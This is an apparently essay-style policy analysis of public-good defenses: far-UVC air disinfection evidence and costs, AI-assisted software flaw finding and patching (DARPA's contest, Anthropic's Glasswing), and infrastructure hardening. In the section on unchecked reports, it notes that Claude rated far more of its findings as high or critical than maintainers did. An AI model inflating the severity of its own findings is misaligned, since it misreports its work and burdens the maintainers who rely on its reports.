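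At the highest intensity, the number of live bacteria fell by 98.4 percent. By the formula above, 3 / (3 + 184) is 1.6 percent, so the lamps were equivalent to 184 extra air changes per hour. The uncertainty range is wide, from 128 to 322, because a small error in the surviving 1.6 percent changes the result a lot. At a much lower intensity, close to a stricter international exposure limit, the reduction was 92 percent, or 35 eACH. That is still more than twice what a powerful portable purifier would achieve in the same chamber. Influenza viruses and seasonal human coronaviruses are easier to inactivate than these bacteria, so the lamps should work better against them.

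Real rooms contain people and furniture, and their air mixes less evenly. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) tested four ceiling lamps against a mouse norovirus in a room where staff were cleaning mouse cages, and found a large reduction.

Even at very high air-change rates, people sitting across a table from each other are less protected than the chamber results imply. A breath can cross the table in a few seconds, while a microbe stays infectious for an average of 19 seconds at a total of 187 air changes per hour and five minutes at the meeting room's 12.

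### Preventing infections

Two older studies suggest that ultraviolet light can prevent disease. In one that Eadie and colleagues describe, 35 percent of guinea pigs that breathed air from tuberculosis patients became infected, compared with 9.5 percent when upper-room lamps were on. In another, from 1942, children in classrooms with upper-room lamps caught less measles and mumps. But the guinea pigs could catch tuberculosis only from the patients' air, while people catch many of their infections in places without lamps.

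In the best recent trial, the benefit was small and uncertain. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) installed 179 conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). They divided each home into two matched zones and randomly chose which zone's devices would run first. After six weeks they switched all the devices off for two weeks, then swapped the zones. They repeated this for seven cycles, from August 2021 to November 2023.

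Residents had 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. The estimated reduction was 9 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22 infections, and the actual difference was 21.

The team added a second analysis because the trial had run longer than planned. This analysis tracked the running total of infections over 110 weeks and found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. Two of the researchers emphasize this more favorable result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026). The original analysis deserves more weight, because the team chose it before seeing the data and both analyses count the same infections.

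The trial was designed to detect a 50 percent reduction, not one as small as 9 percent. The team also put no devices in bedrooms, so we can't tell from the overall result how well the devices worked in the areas that had them. A 9 percent reduction could mean that they stopped nearly all transmission in corridors and dining rooms, if those areas accounted for a tenth of the total, or only a small part of it, if they accounted for half.

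Far-UVC has even less evidence. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared infections among 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes over one winter. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but 31 percent lower in the home with lamps in both.

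Additional lamps are unlikely to cause more infections. With one home in each treatment group and no random assignment, the gap probably reflects other differences. For example, staff cleaned the common rooms daily at the more successful home and weekly at the other. The count also included urinary infections, which clean air would hardly affect. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that bias may explain them. They also cite a systematic review of air treatment that found no clear evidence of fewer respiratory infections. The affiliations listed on their paper include UV Medico, which made the lamps.

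Better trials are under way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes in Nova Scotia. Kristensen and colleagues knew of no other such trial in care homes when they wrote. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly funded trial in French nursing homes, with a crossover design like that of the Australian trial.

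### Skin, eyes and ozone

Far-UVC is less dangerous than conventional germicidal light because living tissue absorbs it strongly. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018) explain in *Far-UVC light* that it can't get through the outer layer of dead skin cells or the surface of the eye, but can pass through bacteria and viruses because they are so small. Eadie and colleagues report that studies in animals and people have found no long-term harm when a filter removes the lamp's longer wavelengths. However, nobody has yet followed people who spent decades under these lamps.

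Experts disagree about how much exposure to allow. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection allows 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours at 222 nanometers. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists allows 478 for skin, about twenty times as much. Even the stricter limit leaves room for useful doses. Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020) inactivated 99.9 percent of two common coronaviruses with 1.7 and 1.2 millijoules per square centimeter (*Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*).

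Ozone is a more practical worry. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the light sets off chemical reactions that form ozone, which can in turn produce fine particles. In the Danish homes, ozone stayed below the instrument's detection limit in preliminary measurements, but the team started a fuller study because most of the existing evidence comes from small, empty rooms. Ventilation removes ozone, so the risk is greatest in poorly ventilated rooms, which also most need cleaner air.

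### What clean air costs

Far-UVC has become much cheaper. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, compares a $500 lamp called the Aerolamp with a high-quality model at $2,500 and with several filters. He was answering Damon Binder, who had argued that filters were cheaper. Kaufman's figures cover five years and 11,000 hours of use. Converted to the cost per square meter of supplying 10 eACH for the whole period, they come to:

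| Room | $500 far-UVC lamps | Commercial purifiers at half speed | Box fans with filters at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $18 | $35 | $53 |
| 240 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $10 | $35 | $53 |
| 240 m², 6 m ceiling | $13 | $85 | $126 |

In the small room, the purifier at full speed costs the same as the lamp but is so loud that people struggle to talk and tend to unplug it. Lamps are silent and do better in large rooms because their light travels further before it hits a wall.

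The lamp figures are less certain than the filter figures, partly because they come from a computer model. They also vary by microbe. In the comments on *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, Kaufman explains that the starting value for the small room, 11.6 eACH, is the median for 25 microbes, with individual values from 0.4 to 44. A filter catches particles regardless of which microbe they contain, so it is a safer choice against an unknown pathogen. Binder accepted that he had missed the cheaper lamp, but thought Kaufman might be too pessimistic about filters at low speed.

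Ventilation is usually the most expensive way to add air changes. *Are far UVC interventions overhyped* mentions an unpublished estimate that one additional air change costs about $136 by ventilation and $14 by germicidal light.

1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimated that upgrading the air in all US commercial buildings would cost about $214 billion. The country has roughly 9 billion square meters of commercial floor space, so this comes to about $24 per square meter, within the range in the table. They valued a 1 percent reduction in the risk of a pandemic twice as bad as Covid-19 at $200 billion, so that benefit alone would nearly cover the cost. They expected the upgrade to do considerably more, cutting the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68 percent, though they admitted that nobody can precisely estimate the effect on a whole population.

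Far-UVC lamps are harder to afford in poorer countries. One commenter on Kaufman's post calculated that an Aerolamp costs about nine months' minimum wage in Nigeria. Kaufman recommended a filter there instead, at less than two months' wages, because it would also remove dust and pollution.

Installation is still at an early stage. Anyone can buy a far-UVC lamp, but most people had never heard of one as of 2025, according to Works in Progress. In Canada, hospitals are preparing to test an upper-air ultraviolet device across entire facilities. Health authorities in Manitoba and British Columbia have signed letters of intent, according to *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), a press release from CHAIR, the coalition that runs the program. The device removed up to 99.7 percent of airborne pathogens in tests at Leeds, and the pilots will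 test whether it also reduces illness.

### Would fewer sick days cover the bill?

1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities cite a model of a restaurant with 30 people in it, where using filters to raise the air changes per hour from 0.8 to 12 prevented 54 Covid-19 infections a year. Most of the people who avoided infection would presumably have been customers. Few would have known where they caught the disease, so the restaurant would gain little business by preventing it.

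An employer is in a better position. Suppose three people share the 30-square-meter room as an office, and each misses three workdays a year because of airborne infections. If each lost day costs the company $300, the infections cost it $2,700 a year. The $500 lamp costs about $103 a year, including electricity, so it pays for itself if it prevents 4 percent of the sick days. Even the uncertain 9 percent reduction from the Australian care homes would be enough. A $2,500 lamp would have to prevent about 19 percent.

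If that is right, cleaning the air in offices needs no subsidy, because the benefit to the employer covers the cost. This is a serious objection to the view that free riding is the main reason too little is spent on clean air. But it holds only if the lamps work and the employer is able to install them. A landlord who pays for lamps gains nothing from tenants taking fewer sick days unless the rent rises.

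If the 9 percent reduction is real, running six or seven devices for a year would prevent one infection in care homes like the Australian ones. At the Aerolamp's price, that is about $700 per infection prevented. Preventing a hospital stay would easily be worth that much, but the savings would go mostly to whoever pays the hospital. Schools have even less to gain financially, since parents bear most of the cost when a child is ill at home.

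### Standards, codes and the example of water

Governments can require building owners to clean the air, as they require fire exits. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets how much clean air per person a building should supply when the risk of infection is high. Outdoor air, filtered air and disinfected air all count toward the total. Classrooms need 20 liters per second per person, so a class of 25 needs 1,800 cubic meters an hour, or 10 air changes an hour in a classroom of 180 cubic meters. At about $18 per square meter, supplying all of that with far-UVC would cost roughly $200 a year for a 60-square-meter classroom, or $8 per person.

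The standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into a building code, but it has given manufacturers a target. Climate Control News' *In-duct air disinfection device* (2026) reports on a product for ventilation ducts that its maker advertises as compliant. But ducts are common mainly in the United States, Canada and Australia. Kaufman estimates that about 10 percent of indoor spaces worldwide have them.

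Most existing rules on indoor air deal with chemical pollutants, not infection. The $65 billion pandemic plan that Congress did not pass in 2021 included $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and improvements to buildings. Even if the full $3.1 billion had gone to buildings, it would have covered less than 2 percent of the $214 billion. The Biden administration also planned to upgrade federal buildings and encouraged, but did not require, schools to spend Covid-19 relief money on ventilation. A building code would cover more buildings, though codes mostly apply to new buildings and major renovations. If a country builds or renovates 2 percent of its floor space each year, half of its floor space will comply after 25 years.

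Advocates often compare clean air with clean water. A century ago, cities in rich countries began to filter and chlorinate their water, and diseases such as typhoid became rare there. The city treated everyone's water and billed them for it, so households did not each have to decide whether to disinfect their own supply or whether their neighbors' health was worth the expense. People who avoided typhoid also didn't pass it on, so customers were also paying to protect people who didn't use the city's water.

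Water treatment shows that voters will accept a permanent charge for protection against infection, but cleaning air is harder to organize. One plant can treat the water for a whole city, and a utility can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Cleaning air requires equipment in every room, in buildings with thousands of owners, and someone has to check that it is still running. During the Danish trial, the researchers found several lamps unplugged. Fire sprinklers are a closer precedent, since owners have to install them in each building and an inspector can see whether they are there.

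### If only half the buildings have lamps

Buterin's 18-fold cut in transmission combines cleaner air (4-fold), rapid testing (3-fold) and a boost to immunity (1.5-fold), all at nearly full coverage. If a measure cuts transmission f-fold but covers only a share c of it, the reproduction number R is multiplied by

1 − c(1 − 1/f).

For cleaner air at half coverage, this is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.625. Testing gives 0.667 and the immune boost 0.833. The product of the three factors is 0.347, a 2.9-fold cut. The table applies the same calculation to three diseases in a population without immunity, using typical values of R.

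| Coverage of each measure | Combined cut | R for a severe flu (starts at 2) | R for the original Covid-19 (starts at 3) | R for measles (starts at 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6-fold | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 0.7 | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 6.1-fold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Half coverage would stop the flu and hold Covid-19 cases almost steady. Measles would keep spreading until coverage reached about 97 percent. Stronger lamps can't make up for missing ones, because even if the air in covered places were perfectly clean, half coverage could at most halve transmission.

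Coverage here means the share of transmission that happens where the measure is in place, not the share of rooms. Putting lamps in the most crowded rooms first therefore raises coverage faster, but coverage stays limited if much of the transmission happens in homes without lamps. If a third of transmission happens at home and no household buys a lamp, fitting all non-residential buildings would give only a 2-fold cut from cleaner air instead of a 4-fold one.

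The calculation also assumes that the measures are independent and that people mix evenly, both of which are unlikely. Rich cities and companies would probably buy all three measures while others bought none. If half of all transmission took place under the full 18-fold protection and the other half under none, transmission would fall 1.9-fold overall, and Covid-19 would still spread with an R of about 1.6.

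The 4-fold figure for cleaner air is not well supported either. The 68 percent reduction estimated by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities is about a 3-fold cut, and the 9 percent reduction in the Australian trial is a 1.1-fold cut. The trial used conventional devices in only part of each building, so it probably understates what full coverage would do. But if 1.1 were right, all three measures together would achieve a 5-fold cut at full coverage and a 1.9-fold cut at half coverage, and most of the protection would come from testing and quarantine.

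### Missing proof, or missing payers?

At present, a lack of proof probably explains more of the gap than free riding among building owners does. An employer who trusted the sick-day calculation would buy the $500 lamp out of self-interest. Very few have done so, and their caution is reasonable given the trial results. It is also reasonable for a school board to be cautious about putting a new kind of ultraviolet light above children.

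Works in Progress explains that nobody has to approve a far-UVC lamp before an office or nightclub installs it, which makes it easy to sell but also means that no trusted authority vouches for it. Hospitals have a different problem, because the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency split the oversight of devices that disinfect whole rooms. *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026) advises hospital staff to check a product's legal status themselves instead of relying on the vendor.

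The proof is missing largely because of free riding. Works in Progress argues that no lamp maker can afford a large trial whose result its competitors could also use. A drug company, by contrast, would have a patent and an approval that covered only its own product.

The trial would not be very expensive by government standards. To detect a 9 percent reduction reliably, researchers would need to record about 3,500 infections, seven times as many as in the Australian trial. At that trial's infection rate, they would have to follow about 50 care homes for a year, or somewhat more because infections cluster within homes. Research Nova Scotia (2023), the provincial research funder, added $1.1 million to the far-UVC trial there. Fifty times that amount, $55 million, would be about 0.026 percent of the cost of the $214 billion upgrade. Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for far-UVC puts such trials last,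 after studies of dose and safety, although Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) describes the technology as a near-term tool.

A convincing trial would persuade employers, and perhaps care homes, to pay for cleaner air. It would do much less to persuade shops, theaters, stations and restaurants, where strangers infect each other and take the infection home. Free riding would remain in those places, and only a building code, a subsidy or public ownership would make up the shortfall in spending. Offering lamps at half price to a random selection of businesses after a successful trial would be a cheap way to measure that shortfall.

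Slow installation matters less today because few buyers are waiting, but it could become the main obstacle if demand rose suddenly. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that physical defenses don't scale up the way AI does, though they also expect large new philanthropic donations for such work. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities guessed in 2023 that far-UVC LEDs, which might be much easier to mass-produce than today's lamps, would take about ten years to reach the market. Filters are easier to get quickly. People can build a crude purifier in minutes from a box fan and a few furnace filters, and in an outbreak they would have a strong private reason to do so, though shops could run out of fans.

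## Finding and patching software flaws automatically

A software repair can protect every computer that runs the program, because copying the repair costs almost nothing, whereas an air cleaner protects only one room. Software repairs should therefore be the easiest of the four defenses to spread, and AI has recently made part of the work very cheap. On an academic test called CyberGym, language models found under 20 percent of the security flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

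Finding a flaw doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers then write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything, and release it. Everyone who runs the program has to install the patch, and until they do, attackers can use the flaw on their machines. AI can now find flaws cheaply, and it can often confirm them and write a patch. But maintainers still decide whether to accept the patch, and users decide when to install it.

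### What machines can repair on their own

The best controlled test so far is the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US research agency DARPA held in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, calls it the largest evaluation of autonomous flaw-finding. Seven teams' systems worked without human help on 54 million lines of real C and Java code, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws.

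DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The patched flaws were 80 percent of those found and 68 percent of those planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

DARPA gives the cost as $152 per successful task, but a task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it or assessing a bug report, and several teams often did the same one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. Language models accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

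The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six of them in C. They wrote 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java code. The lack of C patches could matter, because much of the internet's older software is in C. But six cases are very few, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

After the final, the teams had to work with maintainers instead of a scoring program. DARPA offered them up to $1.4 million more for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The third-place team had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, and one of its researchers said the biggest obstacle was getting permission.

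### Project Glasswing

The AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, use and change.

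Companies that own their code have fixed it quickly. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reported that an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered its survey, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company has not said how many of the verified flaws the partners fixed.

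On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code as of November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most without an outside check, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12 percent of the flaws reported.

In May, maintainers had patched only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to figures posted on a security mailing list at Openwall (2026). That share has since risen, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled in five months, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over that period, maintainers received roughly 650 new reports a month and patched about 100.

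In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The recency of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably wrong, so the true share is probably lower.

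Critics think the project has achieved even less. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 of them added between early September and early November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, and VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Even so, 12 percent is low. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to understand why (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

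Google and OpenAI have built similar agents. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. OpenAI announced its agent, Aardvark, the same month and said it had found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. Neither result measures the share of real flaws that maintainers went on to fix.

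| Where the flaws were | Flaws | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted | 54 found | 43 | 80% |
| DARPA final, real | 18 found | 11 | 61% |
| Firefox 150 | 271 found | 271 | 100% |
| Glasswing partners' software | at least 129,000 verified | not published | unknown |
| Open-source projects, Glasswing | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |

None of these figures shows how many users installed the patches. Anthropic itself warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

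### Code that everyone uses and few people maintain

Mozilla pays engineers to fix Firefox, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other companies build into their products. Companies that use a free library benefit from any repair regardless of who pays for it, so each company can leave the upkeep to the others.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted a large part of the web's traffic. The flaw let outsiders read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory, and it had been in the code for about two years. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks, a dozen large technology companies, which could have afforded to help earlier, each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

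An attacker can also exploit a maintainer's need for help. One volunteer maintained xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 added a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins had slowed by half a second and found the back door before it reached most systems. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) observes that open-source communities had until then assumed that all contributors meant well. Paying a second maintainer whom the first could trust would have been a cheap precaution.

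Funding has grown since then, though mostly for a small number of well-known projects. In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, 60 percent of maintainers said nobody paid them for the work. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation, partly to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. A public fund in Germany pays for the upkeep of important libraries.

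A rough estimate suggests that clearing the Glasswing backlog would cost little compared with what these companies could pay. The estimate assumes that it takes three hours to check a report and 20 hours to write, test and release a patch. Checking all 5,087 reports and patching the 4,458 flaws still open would then take about 104,000 hours and cost about $10 million at $100 an hour. Gartner, a research company, forecast that organizations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026.

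However, money can't immediately produce people who know the code. When the $12.5 million was announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, said that grants alone would not solve the problem. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The backlog is due partly to a lack of funding and partly to the time it takes people to learn the code. If companies had hired more maintainers ten years ago, more people would know the code today.

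### Reports nobody has checked

Bad reports take up some of the time maintainers have. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects for free and sends the results to maintainers without human review. By then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to check only about 6,000. Projects have to ask for the service, and Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted all the findings at once.

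Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published 34 of them by early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (VulnCheck and Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 of those 34 were not security flaws, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. So about a quarter of the reports he had assessed were real security flaws, whereas outside firms confirmed 94 percent across all projects.

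The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's counts any genuine bug, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Curl is also unusually well tested, so it probably has fewer flaws left to find. But maintainers have to deal with the reports they receive, and Claude tends to overstate how serious its findings are. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it was getting so many.

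Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to search open-source code, but it confirms each flaw and includes reproducible evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The project is small, reports its own results, and may have picked responsive maintainers, but the gap between 80 percent and 12 percent is large.

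The free service also does the least for the projects that need the most help. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can keep up with reports of serious flaws, and that many others are overwhelmed. A free report doesn't help a library that has no active maintainer.

### A catalog with one main sponsor

Security teams need a common name for each flaw, or they can't tell whether two warnings describe the same problem. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog provides one. Anyone can use it for free, so it is almost a pure public good. The US government pays for most of it.

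In April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalog of known software flaws, warned that its government contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract for eleven months. Companies worldwide relied on the catalog but had no arrangement ready to replace the government's funding.

The catalog didn't shut down when the extension ended in March 2026. VulnCheck counts 93,450 new entries between January and early November, more than twice the roughly 40,000 added in all of 2024. This growth has made the catalog more useful and more expensive to run properly. The 2025 scare was caused more by poor administration than by unwillingness to pay, but a good that nearly everyone uses should probably not depend on one agency's contract office.

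### Proving code correct, or rewriting it

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property, which can rule out a whole class of flaws, while patching removes them one at a time. Verification has been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

Language models may make verification much cheaper by writing the proofs. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

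A proof covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. It also applies only to the version of the code that somebody verified, so users with an older version don't benefit. But proofs may reduce the burden on maintainers, because a computer can check them and nobody has to judge whether a bug report is plausible.

Another approach is to rewrite old code in a safer language. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust by 2030, which would cost about $100 million. Rust prevents most memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Heartbleed was a memory error, and so are about two-thirds of the flaws with public CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard.

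A single sponsor could pay for the whole project, and everyone could use the result. The project would need such a sponsor because no company, except perhaps the very largest, would gain enough from making its competitors' software safer to justify spending $100 million. If the rewrite prevented one flaw as widespread as Heartbleed, it would very likely be worth the cost.

Translating code into Rust wouldn't fix everything. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The error was in how the code checked certificates, and a faithful translation would have preserved it. Translation also wouldn't stop someone from deliberately adding a back door, as happened with xz. It can introduce new errors, and somebody has to maintain the new version. AI-written patches can also create security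 problems, according to research by the companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News.

### Do companies need any help?

There is a strong case that underprovision isn't a serious problem for software. Companies have good reason to secure products whose failure would drive customers away, and they spend heavily on it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for finding and patching flaws, its business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 of them. Anthropic notes that this patching was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were fixing their own code.

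Shared code can also benefit from this self-interest, since one large company with enough at stake can fix it for everyone. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scans underpin much of its own infrastructure and the internet. The winning systems from DARPA's contest are also free to use.

There is also historical support for the optimists' view. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on resilience points out that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain kinds of flaws. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders could use them on their own code before releasing it, with full access to the system, and the tools ended up mainly helping defense.

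This case is convincing for finding flaws and for patching products whose owners pay for the work. It is weaker for open-source maintenance, where the repair rate has been low even though someone else paid for the search. A company may also sell its repairs instead of sharing them. Red Hat's Lightwell project has fixed 400 open-source flaws and opened its clearinghouse to all Red Hat customers (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). The clearinghouse resembles a club good, which gives Red Hat a reason to do the work but may leave out people who aren't customers.

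At a meeting in July 2025, experts from government, industry and universities argued that companies persistently spend too little on security because each pays the full cost of its own protection while the benefits spread to others (Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026)). They also thought that organizational problems, such as compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, held back defensive AI more than the technology did. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the second fits what DARPA's teams experienced afterwards.

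### After the patch comes out

A patch protects the people who install it and can endanger those who don't. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, so attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was. By convention, whoever finds a flaw withholds the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update, but the patch itself has to be public for anyone to install it.

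Attackers have become faster at using this information. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Moody's findings, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

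Suppose it takes three months for half of all machines to get the patch, and that the same fraction of unpatched machines gets it each day. After five days, 96 percent of machines would still be exposed. To protect 90 percent by then, installers would have to halve the number of unpatched machines every day and a half.

Writing patches faster helps little if installing them takes months. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. If installation takes another 90 days, the whole process takes 104 days. Cutting the two weeks to 45 minutes, the patching time in DARPA's contest, would only shorten the process to about 90 days.

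Most flaws never lead to an attack, which makes the delay less alarming. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them, perhaps partly because the patches arrived in time. Even at that rate, this year's 93,450 catalog entries would include about 420 exploited flaws. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make exploiting flaws faster and cheaper. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, concludes that AI currently favors attackers and may do so for some time (Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

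Patch releases are harder to time when many vendors share the same code. If one vendor releases a patch before the others are ready, the other vendors' customers are exposed, so all the vendors have to agree on a date. The security specialist Katie Moussouris expects many more of these joint releases as AI-assisted researchers examine the same basic code (Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*).

Some people install patches late because they gain little from installing them early. Heartbleed's patch was free and available the day the flaw became public, but nearly three years later the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable servers and devices. Many of their owners may not have known their systems were vulnerable, or had little to lose if a device leaked someone else's data.

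Some organizations have good reasons to delay installing updates. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and an organization that had tested it first would have avoided the damage. Browsers and phones avoid much of the delay by updating automatically, so the maker can protect nearly all users at once. That works where a brief failure is only an annoyance, but a hospital or water utility may be unable to restart its equipment for an update at all.

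## Hardening water, power and health systems

A hospital or water utility that can't restart its equipment for an update has to protect it in other ways. Hardening means making a system more difficult to break into and easier to keep running after a break-in. Most of the work is routine. A water utility changes the default passwords on its pump controls, takes the controls off the public internet, and replaces computers whose makers no longer issue patches. It keeps backups where an intruder can't erase them, stocks spare parts, and trains staff to run the plant by hand.

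Being able to run equipment by hand can matter more than any change to the software. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within about six hours, largely because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a 100-day project on AI-enabled attacks against life-saving services, likewise expects that good solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity.

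AI may weaken this fallback. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labor in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. If a utility lets experienced operators go to save money, it loses the people who could run the plant without computers.

### Why a pump controller is harder to patch than a laptop

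Water plants and power grids depend on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps in response to sensor readings. Utilities often keep them for 15 or 20 years, long after the maker has stopped supporting them. A controller may have to run day and night, so to restart it for a security patch, the utility must plan a shutdown or switch to a second pump. Someone should also test the patch first on a spare, identical controller, which a small utility may not own, because a fault could overflow a tank or release too much chlorine.

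Some weaknesses can't be patched. Many older controllers execute any correctly formatted command because the communication standard they use has no way to check who sent it. The utility then has to keep strangers off the network, which makes more work for its staff. An operator who used to check a remote well from home now has to drive there.

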